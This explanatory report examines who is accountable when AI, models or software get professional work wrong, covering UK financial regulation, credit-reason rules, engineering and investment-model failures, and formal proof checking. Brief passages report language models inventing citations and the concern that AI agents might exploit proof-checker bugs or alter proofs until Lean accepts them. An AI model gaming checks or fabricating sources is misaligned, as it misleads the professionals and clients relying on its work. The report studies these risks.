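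HCR Law reports that the FCA considers it reasonable to expect managers to understand the AI they are accountable for. Some in the industry have objected that it is too burdensome to hold managers accountable for AI they do not fully understand. That objection is strong if managers must understand how the AI reaches each output, but much weaker if they must understand its risks. A head of lending who cannot explain how a pricing model set a particular price can still know that the model learned from old loans, that it may fail in a recession, and how much the lender could lose before anyone noticed.

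It may not be obvious which manager is responsible. UK regulators have maintained that firms do not need a senior manager specifically for AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects attention to fall on the chief operations function in many firms, because that function usually covers technology. For the loan-pricing model, the head of lending seems at least as likely to be responsible. The answer is clearer for some banks. Since 2024, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial soundness, has expected banks that calculate their capital with their own models to make a senior manager responsible for model risk.

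The FCA's conduct rules require senior managers who delegate their responsibilities to choose an appropriate person and oversee the work effectively. As in North Carolina, the wording does not clearly cover AI. Even so, another rule requires managers to take reasonable steps to ensure effective control of the business, however it does its work.

### The Mills Review

In July 2026, Sheldon Mills, a departing FCA official, published a review that the regulator's board had commissioned. Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, describes five roles that a human can have when working with AI. Applied to loan pricing, they would look roughly like this:

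| Human's role | Example in loan pricing | How the Senior Managers Regime copes, according to Mills |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | An analyst asks the AI to summarise past defaults | Works well |
| Collaborator | The analyst and the AI develop a pricing formula together | Works well |
| Consultant | The AI recommends a price and the analyst decides | Works well, but the analyst may need to challenge the AI |
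| Approver | The AI prepares prices and the analyst authorises them | Accountability is clear, but oversight is harder |
| Observer | The AI sets prices within agreed limits and the analyst monitors the results | Human control is hard to prove, and accountability is harder to exercise |

In the first three roles, a human makes the decision and can give reasons for it. An approver authorises a decision that the AI has already prepared. Nobody can rework 500 prices a day, and if the AI is opaque, the approver cannot tell which ones to check more closely. An observer sees only the results, which for loans may arrive months too late. The AI may also become less reliable as the market changes, so the tests that a manager relied on at launch may no longer be good evidence of its reliability.

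Mills warns that, without guidance, people could become less able to control what the AI does or to identify who was responsible in practice. This is in slight tension with the finding that accountability remains clear. Probably the firm will still have a named manager on record, but it will be hard to decide which steps were reasonable for a manager who could not foresee the error.

The distinction between consultant and approver may also be less clear than it appears in the table, because an analyst who accepts every recommendation is in effect an approver. Mills acknowledges that human oversight weakens when reviewers have too much to do or trust the AI too readily, so the regime could also come under strain when the human is in the consultant role.

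Mills warns that firms may be unable to explain how an AI system produced a result or why they should rely on it. He is particularly concerned about consistency, because a firm may have to show why it treated one customer differently from another. He writes, "A useful answer is not enough if the basis for it cannot be reconstructed." This standard is stricter than anything NSPE required of Engineer A. A borrower may have good reason to ask why a neighbour with the same income got a cheaper loan, a question of fairness that doesn't arise in the design of a steel joint.

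Firms that responded to the review wanted clearer guidance on what counts as reasonable steps, but not a new accountability regime. On October 19, the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practices from its work with firms, which it updated on December 1. The guide is meant to help firms apply existing rules, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026). It also warns against overreliance on AI providers, as O'Hanlon reports in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (2026).

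Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, complains that the guide does little to clarify what the regulator expects. Managers still need to take it seriously, because non-binding examples of good practice tend to influence the questions that supervisors ask, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) predicted before the guide came out. In late November the FCA followed it with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for firms and technology providers that develop agentic products.

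The regime may also change. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) describes a bill before Parliament and a second phase of reform, which the law firm hopes will remove at least half of firms' administrative burden. Reducing that burden would not necessarily change what counts as reasonable steps.

### Accountants and auditors

In finance, auditors come closest to sealing their work, since they sign an opinion on a company's accounts. Many national accountancy bodies base their ethical rules on the code of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants, which added provisions on technology that took effect in December 2024. Accountants who intend to use a technology's output must determine whether it is appropriate for the purpose. They should consider, among other things, whether the tool has been properly tested for that purpose, and whether they can understand and explain it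 or have access to an expert who can. The code also warns of automation bias, the tendency to favour a computer's output even when there is reason to doubt it.

Auditors have an additional duty to keep records. Under International Standard on Auditing 230, an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit must be able to understand from the file what the team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. If an auditor uses AI to pick out the unusual agreements from a set of 5,000 loan agreements, the file should show why the auditor trusted the selection. For instance, the team might have read a sample of the agreements the AI passed over and found nothing unusual. The file does not have to show how the AI interpreted each agreement.

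### When a borrower can demand reasons

Under all of these rules, a firm explains its work mainly to show that the work is sound or that someone is in control of it. The law on credit decisions differs because it entitles the applicant to reasons even if the decision was correct.

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific, principal reasons, or offer to give them on request. The lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, and the reasons it gives must be the ones that led to the refusal. If a model rejects an applicant because of a short employment history but the lender cites high debt in its letter, the lender has broken the rule, even if the applicant would certainly have defaulted and validators found the model excellent.

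Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of employment" can be a sufficient reason, even if the lender does not say how many points the applicant lost for it. The lender has to know which factors mattered most, but not every step from the application to the refusal.

Giving specific reasons can still be difficult when the model is opaque. In a 2022 circular on complex algorithms, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, said that lenders cannot excuse a missing or vague reason by saying their technology is too complicated to understand. Many lenders estimate the reasons afterwards with a separate method, such as changing one input at a time to see how the score changes. The CFPB cautioned that these methods only approximate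 the model, and that lenders must be able to check that the approximation is accurate. A language model's explanation of its own output is even less reliable, because it can be plausible but have little to do with how the result was produced. In a 2023 circular, the CFPB added that lenders cannot just pick the closest reason from its sample form if that reason does not reflect what actually happened.

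The CFPB may have withdrawn this guidance. In May 2025, it withdrew 67 guidance documents but left Regulation B unchanged, according to Regulatory Council, which does not specify whether the two circulars were among them. Either way, the duty to give specific reasons comes from the regulation, which contains no exception for complex models. Regulatory Council suggests that banks sample refusals in which AI played a part and check whether anyone can reconstruct the reasons for each one.

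The US rule mainly covers refusals, so it would often not help customers whose loans are priced by the loan-pricing model. If the lender offers a worse rate than the applicant asked for and the applicant accepts it, Regulation B does not require the lender to give reasons. A separate federal rule generally requires lenders to notify borrowers who get materially worse terms because of their credit reports, but lenders do not have to explain how their model set the price.

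The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people subject to some automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit information company, had found her not creditworthy enough. The Court of Justice held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. If the company believes the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

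This right applies to automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Having an analyst approve each decision is unlikely to exempt a lender if the analyst merely follows the score. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21, 2023), the same court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

The Dun & Bradstreet ruling is demanding, but it does not necessarily rule out opaque models. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. A lender could rerun the application with one figure changed and tell the borrower, for example, that another €300 of monthly income would have reduced the interest rate from 8% to 6%. The lender can do this without looking inside the model, but the model must behave consistently. If a language model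 sets the rates and can give the same application 8% on one run and 6% on the next, the extra €300 may not be the reason for the lower rate.

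## Who was blamed when software, models or AI got professional work wrong?

Engineers and investment firms relied on computers for decades before generative AI, and some of the resulting failures ended in public inquiries, lawsuits or penalties. Most involved conventional software, so somebody could in principle have explained the error, but that did little to protect the people who had relied on the software. Courts and regulators mostly asked what those people had checked and what they said after learning of the error.

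### The Hartford Civic Center roof

The roof of an arena in Hartford, Connecticut, fell 83 feet to the floor under heavy snow at 4:19 a.m. on January 18, 1978. About 5,000 basketball fans had left hours earlier, and the collapse injured nobody.

The engineers of the Hartford Civic Center Coliseum had proposed an unusual roof to save money, a 300-by-360-foot grid of steel bars in two main layers, resting on four legs. They used state-of-the-art computer analysis to verify that it was safe. Martin and Delatte (2001), in *Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse*, explain that the computer model was simpler than the real roof. It included the top and bottom layers and the main diagonal bars between them, but left out the smaller bars meant to brace the top layer. It also applied the roof's weight only at the main joints. Lev Zetlin Associates, which investigated the collapse for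 the city, concluded that a fuller model would have shown the designer that the roof was unstable.

The bracing mattered because a slender bar under compression bows sideways, or buckles, long before the steel would crush. By the standard formula, doubling the distance between braces cuts the load that makes a bar buckle to a quarter. The outer top bars should have been braced every 15 feet but were effectively braced only every 30, so by that formula they could carry only about a quarter of the intended load. The investigators calculated that the load on the worst-affected bars exceeded their capacity by 852%. On the night it fell, the roof was carrying 66 to 73 pounds per square foot, about half of what it should have been able to hold.

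The engineers had plenty of warning. While the frame was still on the ground, the inspection agency told them that parts of it were sagging too much. Once the frame was lifted into place, it sagged twice as much as the computer had predicted. The engineers replied that such differences between theory and reality were to be expected. A subcontractor then found that the outside panels would not fit the distorted frame, and the project manager told him to deal with it or be responsible for delays. The year after the roof was finished, a member of the public said that it looked unsafe, and the engineers and the contractor assured the city that it was fine.

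Measuring the roof's sag was a good way to test the computer's answer without knowing how the program worked. The roof sagged twice as much as the program had predicted, but the engineers kept trusting the program.

Responsibility was harder to establish. The construction manager had refused to hire a structural engineer to inspect the work, calling it a waste of money, and after the collapse he denied all responsibility on the grounds that the cause was a design error. The city had not required the independent review it usually wanted for projects of that size. Experts also disagreed about the cause. A second firm thought the bars had twisted before they bowed, though it too found gross design errors. A consultant for the architect's insurer blamed a faulty weld where the scoreboard joined the roof. The engineers disputed the main report. All the parties settled out of court six years after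 the collapse, so no judge ruled on whether it was negligent to rely on the computer.

### The Sleipner A platform

In August 1991 the concrete base of Sleipner A, an offshore platform for the Norwegian oil company Statoil, sank in a fjord. According to SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation, the impact with the seabed registered 3.0 on the Richter scale, and the total loss was about $700 million. As at Hartford, no one was injured.

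The base was a cluster of 24 hollow concrete cells, with a triangular frame called a tricell wherever three of them met. Its designers used finite element analysis, which divides a structure into many small pieces and calculates the forces in each. They used 23,000 pieces, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss*. But the analysis approximated the tricells badly, and SINTEF found that it underestimated the shear stresses there by 47%. Shear stress pushes one part of a wall to slide past the next. If the computed figure was 47% too low, the real stress was nearly twice what the designers thought.

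According to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Failure of an Offshore Platform*, the tricell wall that failed had no stirrups, the steel loops that strengthen concrete against shear, because the analysis had badly underestimated the forces. If the stirrups had continued higher up the wall, or certain other bars had been about half a metre longer, the tricell could have withstood roughly another 20 metres of water. The designers had little reason to make either change while they believed the computed forces.

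Statoil blamed the analysis in part, but also found that the reinforcement was badly detailed and that nobody had designed the tricell joint separately. The builder, Norwegian Contractors, held its own inquiry and tested eight full-scale sections, which confirmed the same main causes, according to Draugen Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018).

These were technical inquiries into the cause, so they are better evidence of how the mistake happened than of who was legally at fault. The investigators traced the error to how the designers had approximated the tricell in NASTRAN, a popular program. Engineers could have explained how NASTRAN worked, but that would not have improved the approximation. The conference paper *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997) recommended more teaching of basic structural mechanics and better coordination between preliminary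 design and the full computer analysis. Both would make it easier to notice when a detailed result is wrong by half, which a rough calculation on paper can often reveal.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways

The collapse at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City is the closest real counterpart to the steel schedule, although no computer was to blame. It involved steel connections on drawings that one engineer had sealed after another company proposed a change.

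On July 17, 1981, two walkways hanging above the hotel lobby fell, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186. The Missouri Court of Appeals' *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988) describes the original drawings, which hung both walkways, one above the other, from the same long steel rods. Each connection to the rods would have held up only one walkway. The steel fabricator had trouble making this and proposed two sets of rods, one running from the roof to the fourth-floor walkway and the other from there to the second-floor walkway. The lower walkway would then hang from the upper one, doubling the load on the upper connections. Those connections failed about a year after the hotel was finished.

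Daniel Duncan, the project engineer, approved the change. When a technician at his firm asked about it, Duncan said that it was "basically the same as the one rod concept". He also assured an architect that it was safe, but the court inferred that he had never done the calculations to check. Even the original connections did not meet the city's building code, so a proper check of either version would have exposed a problem.

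Duncan argued that engineers customarily leave such connections to the fabricator. The court held that Missouri's licensing statute made the engineer responsible for the connections no matter who designed them, and that custom could not override the statute. Because the statute exempted the fabricator's employees from licensing, passing responsibility to them would have left no licensed engineer answerable for the connections. The same reasoning would apply at least as strongly to an AI tool, which cannot hold a licence.

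Jack Gillum, the firm's president, had put his seal on the drawings. The court said this gave him a non-delegable duty, meaning he remained liable if the task was done improperly, even after giving it to someone else. He therefore faced discipline for Duncan's failures as well as his own, which included sealing a drawing without reviewing it or making sure anyone else had. The state board revoked both engineers' licences and the firm's certificate.

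The engineers had also missed a second chance to find the problem. During construction, the hotel's atrium roof collapsed because of poor workmanship, and the owner paid the firm extra to check the design of the whole atrium. Gillum promised to look personally at every connection in the hotel. The firm checked only the roof steel, but reported that it had checked the walkways and found them satisfactory. This counted as misconduct separate from the faulty design.

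The engineers argued on appeal that their failure to specify high-strength steel for the rods had not caused the collapse, because the rods did not break. The court answered that causation is a matter for negligence claims. The engineers were subject to discipline once the faulty design had gone into the building with their approval, "whether or not any collapse subsequently occurred". This bears on the weak connection in the steel schedule, which also held.

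The case can also help an engineer decide how to check 200 connections. The commission that heard the evidence distinguished simple connections, which a fabricator can look up in a standard manual, from special ones. A connection could be special because it carried concentrated loads or because the whole structure would fall if it failed. The firm's own procedures called for a detailed check of every special connection, and an engineer checking an AI-generated schedule could start with those.

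However, the engineers lost their licences for more than missing an error. The main charge was gross negligence, which the commission defined as "conscious indifference to a professional duty". An engineer who carefully checked 200 connections and overlooked two has probably not shown such indifference. Gillum was also held responsible for Duncan's wrongdoing, but an AI tool has no professional duty to be indifferent to. So in a similar Missouri case about AI, the board would probably have to show that the engineer who sealed the work was indifferent. Other states' rules can be easier to break. In North Carolina, for example, an engineer breaks the rules if they cannot demonstrate responsible charge.

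### A low bid and a software licence

M.A. Mortenson, a large US construction contractor, lost money because of faulty software. It tried to recover the loss from the software's maker in Washington State and failed.

In December 1993, Mortenson used a program called Precision Bid Analysis to prepare a bid for work on a Seattle hospital. On the day of the bid, the program displayed the message "Abort: Cannot find alternate" 19 times. Mortenson submitted the bid anyway and won the contract. It then learned that its price was about $1.95 million lower than intended, according to the Supreme Court of Washington's *MA Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software Corporation* (2000).

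Timberline, the developer, already knew about the bug. In an internal memo from May 1993, about seven weeks before Mortenson's order, Timberline described problems that arose only when four conditions were met, and concluded that the problems did not appear major. Other customers apparently ran into the same bug, and Timberline sent some of them a newer version. Timberline's lead programmer later acknowledged that recreating the four conditions could reproduce Mortenson's error message. Mortenson could therefore explain what had gone wrong much better than most users of AI could.

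This made no difference, because Timberline's licence limited its liability to the fee Mortenson had paid for the software. The licence was printed on the disk pouches and inside the manuals, but Mortenson said it had never seen the terms. Following an earlier case, the court held that Mortenson had accepted the terms by using the software, whether or not it had read them. The court also found the limit fair enough to enforce, partly because Mortenson was an experienced national contractor that had bought licensed software from Timberline before. Justice Sanders dissented. In his view, the contract was complete when Timberline's dealer signed the purchase order, so the licence was only a proposal to change it, and a trial should have decided whether Mortenson had agreed.

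Mortenson lost without a trial. The court never decided whether the software was legally defective, and it did not need to decide whether submitting a bid after 19 error messages was careless. The case therefore offers little guidance on fault, but it shows that a vendor can know about a bug, sell the program anyway, and leave a business customer with nearly all of the loss.

### Errors in investment models

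The clearest rulings on faulty models come from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment advisers. In its cases, compensation for the error can be separated from penalties for hiding it and penalties for not testing for it.

AXA Rosenberg managed money for institutions with a computer model that made investment decisions with little human involvement. One part of the model estimated risks, such as having too much money in one industry, and another part, the Optimizer, used those estimates to choose a portfolio. Some of the estimates reached the Optimizer as decimals and others as percentages, and two programmers made a mistake in the code that should have converted them to the same scale. A risk of 5% entered as 0.05 instead of 5, for example, would have only a hundredth of its proper weight. The error effectively disabled one of the model's main protections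 against risk.

The SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011) describes an error in a risk model that went undetected for more than two years. The affiliate that built the model ran simulations before putting the new version into use in April 2007, but these did not reveal the error, and nobody independently checked the two programmers' code. An employee found the error in June 2009, after noticing that a newer version of the model gave unexpectedly different results. The difference showed that something was wrong, but someone then had to examine the model itself to find out what.

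The employee wanted to fix the error at once, but a senior official told the staff who knew about it to keep quiet and not to fix it yet. The firm corrected the model that autumn, but its chief executive did not hear about the error until late November. Meanwhile, when clients complained about poor results, the firm blamed market volatility. They learned of the error only in April 2010, after the SEC had announced that it would examine the firm.

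The error affected 608 of the firm's 1,421 client portfolios and cost them about $216.8 million. The AXA Rosenberg companies agreed to repay all of it and to pay a $25 million penalty. Barr Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder, was the official who had ordered the silence. The SEC (2011) announced that he would pay $2.5 million and accept a lifetime ban from the securities industry. Insurance Journal's *AXA Rosenberg Settles Coding Lawsuit for $65 Million* (2011) reported that a private lawsuit over the same error also ended in a settlement.

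The compensation covered losses from the entire time the error existed, including the two years when nobody knew about it. The penalty had different grounds. Much of the SEC's order concerns what the firm told clients, and left out, after June 2009. But the SEC also found that the affiliate had broken a rule requiring advisers to have adequate compliance procedures, because it had not done enough quality control on the code before using it. That is a violation by itself, so the firm could have faced a penalty even if it had told clients the day it found the error. The SEC did not treat the coding error itself as a violation.

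These were the first enforcement actions to arise from errors in a quantitative investment model, according to the SEC's *AXA Rosenberg*. Later cases put more weight on testing. In 2018, the SEC acted against four Transamerica companies whose mutual funds and other products had relied on models from an affiliate, Aegon USA Investment Management. A single junior analyst had developed the models, which were full of errors. SEC Actions' *Untested, Error Ridden Models Yield $97 Million SEC Settlement* adds that the analyst had an MBA but no experience managing portfolios or formal training in modelling.

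Transamerica had not confirmed that the models worked as intended, and at times it named a more senior employee as the sole portfolio manager, according to Law360's *SEC Action Brings Lessons for Quantitative Fund Managers*. When the firms learned about the errors, they stopped using the models without telling investors why. They agreed to pay investors $97.6 million, which the SEC's *Transamerica Entities to Pay $97 Million to Investors* (2018) breaks down into $53.3 million in improper gains, $8 million in interest and a $36.3 million penalty.

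The SEC also penalised two executives. Bradley Beman, the affiliate's former global chief investment officer, paid $65,000, partly because he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the funds' models worked. Kevin Giles, its former director of new initiatives, paid $25,000 for contributing to the failures in its compliance procedures. The SEC announced no charge against the analyst who made the mistakes. In the loan-pricing case, the same approach would put the lender and its managers at more risk than the analyst, at least if the analyst was junior and hid nothing.

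The two US settlements are weaker evidence of the law than a contested ruling would be, because the firms and executives neither admitted nor denied the findings. The same is true of the SEC's order against Two Sigma, an investment firm that agreed in January 2025 to pay $90 million in penalties, largely for poor control over its models. The SEC found that employees had identified weaknesses in the models by March 2019, but the firm did not deal with them until August 2023.

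In September 2025, the SEC charged Jian Wu, a former Two Sigma employee, with secretly altering at least fourteen models he had helped create. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that he made the models copy the forecasts of other Two Sigma models while claiming that their forecasts were unique, and earned millions of dollars in bonuses as a result. Some clients lost at least $165 million, which Two Sigma repaid. Prosecutors announced criminal charges on the same day. These are allegations, but the SEC had already penalised Two Sigma for leaving its models open to this sort of interference.

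Two Sigma's case also shows that a test is evidence only about the version tested. If a vendor updates an AI system after a bank has validated it, the bank may be in a similar position even if nobody acted dishonestly.

### Invented sources in reports and court documents

In the best-known professional failures involving generative AI, language models made up sources and the professionals who used the text did not look them up.

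In 2025, Deloitte, an accounting and consulting firm, produced a report for Australia's employment department on the system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited nonexistent research. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version that October, disclosed that it had used a generative AI model, and agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee. The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

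A month later, The Independent, a news outlet in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, reported false citations in a health workforce plan that the provincial government had paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million to write. Deloitte's Canadian firm stood by its recommendations and said it had not used AI to write the report, but had used it to support a small number of the research citations.

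Deloitte's recommendations may have been sound, as it says, but that does not fully answer the complaint, because a client also pays for the evidence behind them. If some of that evidence is invented, the client has to check the rest before relying on any of it, which is work it had paid Deloitte to do. Deloitte agreed the Australian refund with its client, so the refund does not establish that the firm was negligent.

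Courts have been much harsher with lawyers. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court in London considered two cases together. In the first, a barrister acting for a homeless man had cited five cases that did not exist. Another judge had already ordered the barrister and the law centre on the case to pay £2,000 each towards the other side's costs. The barrister denied using AI to produce the citations, but the High Court concluded that the barrister had either invented them deliberately or used AI and been untruthful about it. Either was serious enough to count as contempt of court, but the court referred the barrister to the professional regulator instead of starting contempt proceedings.

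In the second case, 18 of the 45 authorities the claimant's side cited did not exist. The client had done the research with AI tools, and the solicitor had relied on it without checking. The court thought it extraordinary that a lawyer would depend on a client for legal research. It said lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, and so must lawyers who rely on someone else's research. The Hyatt case was similar in that it did not matter that somebody else was supposed to have designed the connections.

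Cases like these are common. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It contained several hundred decisions by the end of 2025 and has kept growing. Many of the people who filed invented citations were representing themselves, so not all of the cases involve professionals.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published decision in which a licensing board disciplined an engineer, or a court awarded damages, over an engineering design that AI had produced. NSPE's Case 24-2 comes closest, but its facts are invented. The lack of decisions is weak evidence that AI designs have been safe, because engineers may have caught the errors before construction, or the parties may have settled privately. Public rulings are also slow. Missouri's board did not file its complaint until more than two years after the walkways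 fell, and the appeal court ruled four years after that. If a building designed with an AI tool in 2025 fails next year, there may be no ruling until the 2030s.

### Would the same pattern hold for harder AI work?

When courts and regulators ruled on a professional's conduct in these cases, they did not accept the defence that someone or something else had made the original mistake. Their rulings depended mainly on whether the professional had checked the work and been honest about it. None got into trouble merely for being unable to explain how a tool worked, which gives some support to the view that proper checking can make up for the lack of such an explanation.

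But the support is limited, because hardly anyone in these cases had checked the work properly. Cases become public when the failure is glaring, such as approving a walkway without doing the calculations or ordering staff to hide an error. An engineer who checks a design carefully and still misses something is less likely to face a disciplinary hearing, and the firm's insurer may settle the claim privately. The closest example of a careful party is the wind-farm contractor in *MT Højgaard*, which had to pay anyway because it had promised a result.

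The AI cases are also unusually easy to decide, because anyone with access to a legal database can check in a minute or two whether a case exists, and a lawyer who didn't look has no good excuse. The loan-pricing model is much harder to check. A diligent analyst could spend weeks testing it and still miss the error, and no court or regulator in these cases had to decide whether that much testing would be enough.

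The AXA Rosenberg case is probably the best guide to the harder ones. The firm's simulations did not reveal the error. An employee found it two years later by comparing two versions of the model and tracing the difference to a missing conversion in the code. If the faulty part had been a large neural network, the comparison could still have shown that something was wrong, but there would have been no faulty line of code to find. The firm might then have had to choose between abandoning the model and knowingly using a faulty one.

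## Can checking an output replace explaining it?

Checking an output can arguably replace explaining it, because people usually want to know how someone reached an answer to decide whether to trust it. If a second, independent method confirms the answer, how it was reached no longer matters, and a lucky guess is as good as a careful derivation. On this view, an engineer who has a sound justification for a design loses nothing by not having an explanation of how it was produced.

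The argument assumes that a second method exists and that somebody has applied it properly. Both assumptions are safe for some kinds of work and badly wrong for others.

### Checking one beam

For example, a steel beam might span 8 metres, rest on a simple support at each end, and carry 20 kilonewtons per metre (about the weight of two tonnes), with the design code's safety factors already included in that load. The beam bends most in the middle, where the bending moment is wL²/8 (w is the load per metre and L is the span). That comes to 20 × 8² ÷ 8, or 160 kNm.

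To resist that moment, the beam needs a large enough plastic modulus, a measure of how well a cross-section resists bending, which engineers can look up in steel tables. The required value is the moment divided by the strength of the steel, or about 582 cm³ for 275 MPa steel.

Suppose the AI tool has proposed a section of 450 cm³. That section can carry only about 124 kNm, 23% less than required, so it fails the check. The engineer can reject it without knowing whether the tool misread the span, assumed a stronger steel or made the number up.

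Accepting a beam takes more work than rejecting one. A section of 600 cm³ would pass this check, but the engineer would still have to confirm that it won't sag too much, buckle sideways or fail in shear near the supports. Standard methods exist for all of these, so checking works well for ordinary beams. But the checks rely on the same inputs. If the tool left out some rooftop machinery and the real load is 30 kN per metre, the moment is 240 kNm and the 600 cm³ section is much too weak, even though every calculation was correct.

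### Problems without a simple check

No design-code formula covers a joint where six steel tubes meet at odd angles. The engineer would probably check it with finite element analysis, which can also be wrong, as it was for the Sleipner A platform. A separate model by another team would be better evidence, and a physical test would be better still, though the test might cost more than the design.

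Default forecasts are even harder to check. Suppose the loan-pricing model predicts that 2% of borrowers will default and the true rate is 4%. Out of the first 100 loans to reach an outcome, the analyst would expect two defaults and might see four. But even if the model were right, about 14% of such batches would contain four or more defaults, so four is weak evidence of an error. After 1,000 loans, 40 defaults instead of 20 would be very hard to attribute to chance, but the lender would already have made 1,000 mispriced loans.

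A lender cannot rely on results alone, because the validator who questioned the collections calls could have stopped the model before the first loan was made.

Some fields routinely check work independently. For *Controlling Context* (2025), researchers interviewed software and chip design engineers, expecting accuracy to be their main worry about generative AI. Seven of them gave opinions on its accuracy, but none saw it as a reason not to use the tools. Checking in chip design regularly catches errors, whoever made them, but it already takes up more than half of the development effort. This supports the argument that checking can replace explanation, though the interviews recorded engineers' opinions and didn't measure how many errors get through.

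### Why spot checks fail

An engineer who has two days to review 200 connections may be tempted to check only a sample. Suppose two of the connections are bad, and the engineer picks 20 at random and checks them perfectly. The chance that the sample misses the first bad connection is 180/200, and if it does, the chance that it also misses the second is 179/199. Multiplying these gives about an 81% chance of missing both, so the engineer has only about a 19% chance of finding at least one.

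Larger samples help slowly. Checking 100 connections raises the chance to about 75%, and the engineer would have to check 155 to reach 95%.

Random sampling is a good way to detect work that is generally poor. If 40 of the 200 connections were bad, a sample of 20 would include at least one of them about 99% of the time. But a structure can fail at a single joint, so an engineer also needs to find rare errors.

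A better plan is to have a conventional program repeat the standard calculations for all 200 connections, which takes seconds once someone has set it up. The engineer can then spend the two days on the special connections and anything else the program does not cover, including whether the input forces were right.

### A proof that nobody had read

The strongest example of checking without understanding comes from mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that there was no paper, just a four-page note and source code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The code was 17 million lines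 long and would take more than six months to read at one line per second without sleep.

The proof's correctness was settled within a day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things volunteers confirmed. The formal statement of the hypothesis was correct, because experts had already vetted it as part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The code compiled. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly the one in Mathlib. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

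Very little of this required a person to read the proof. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap*, two files contain the whole claim, and the other 175,185 support it. The log in Sutherland (2026), *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, shows that one of the independent checkers processed the full proof in under 28 minutes.

The checkers can also have bugs. In 2026, AI models became very good at finding them, and some people began to worry that an AI agent would exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026) reports that he has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. He nevertheless built a checker that comes with a proof that it can never accept a false proof, and the volunteers used it on Alpöge's code.

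The Lean and Mathlib communities ended their statement by looking forward to work explaining the proof's new ideas. Mathematicians therefore knew the Riemann hypothesis was true before most of them had any idea why.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says that he believes results checked in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority. He says he does not know a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. His description is fair, but nearly all professional work relies on authority in the same way. The engineer who used 275 MPa for the beam took that figure on authority too. The reliability of the authority matters more, as does whether the person relying on it understands exactly what it has confirmed.

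### Was it the right problem?

A check can confirm only that an output meets a specification. Experts wrote and vetted the specification for the Riemann hypothesis before any proof existed, but for most outputs nobody has done this in advance.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows how easily a specification can go wrong. The post gives a short piece of Lean code that appears to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The code compiles, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would never accept a proof of it, so a more dangerous mistake is a statement that is true but isn't the one intended, because its proof would pass.

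In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Xena counts 290 theorems with code and finds around 38 where the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a conjecture open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main results, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the paper could easily assume that it did.

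Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION*, point out that an AI system translating a proof from English into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. They show that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, does not correspond to the written proof. Lean's acceptance is still evidence for the theorem it checked, but not for the written argument. An engineer could make the same mistake by carefully checking a computer model of a building and then sealing drawings that do not match it.

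A building's requirements have no complete statement like the two files that state the Riemann hypothesis. They depend on the soil, the weather, the fire rules, the fabricator's equipment and the owner's plans for the top floor. Much of this information is never collected in one document, and nobody may have thought about some of it until an engineer asks.

### Tying a language model to solvers

Engineering has solvers, conventional programs that calculate how a structure behaves, but no equivalent of Lean. In *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design*, Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026) connected a language model to several solvers and had it design a floating foundation for a 20-megawatt offshore wind turbine. The model selects what to calculate next. The solvers optimise the structure's shape and size and test it against simulated wind and waves. If a result breaks a limit from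 the design rules, the system changes the design and tries again.

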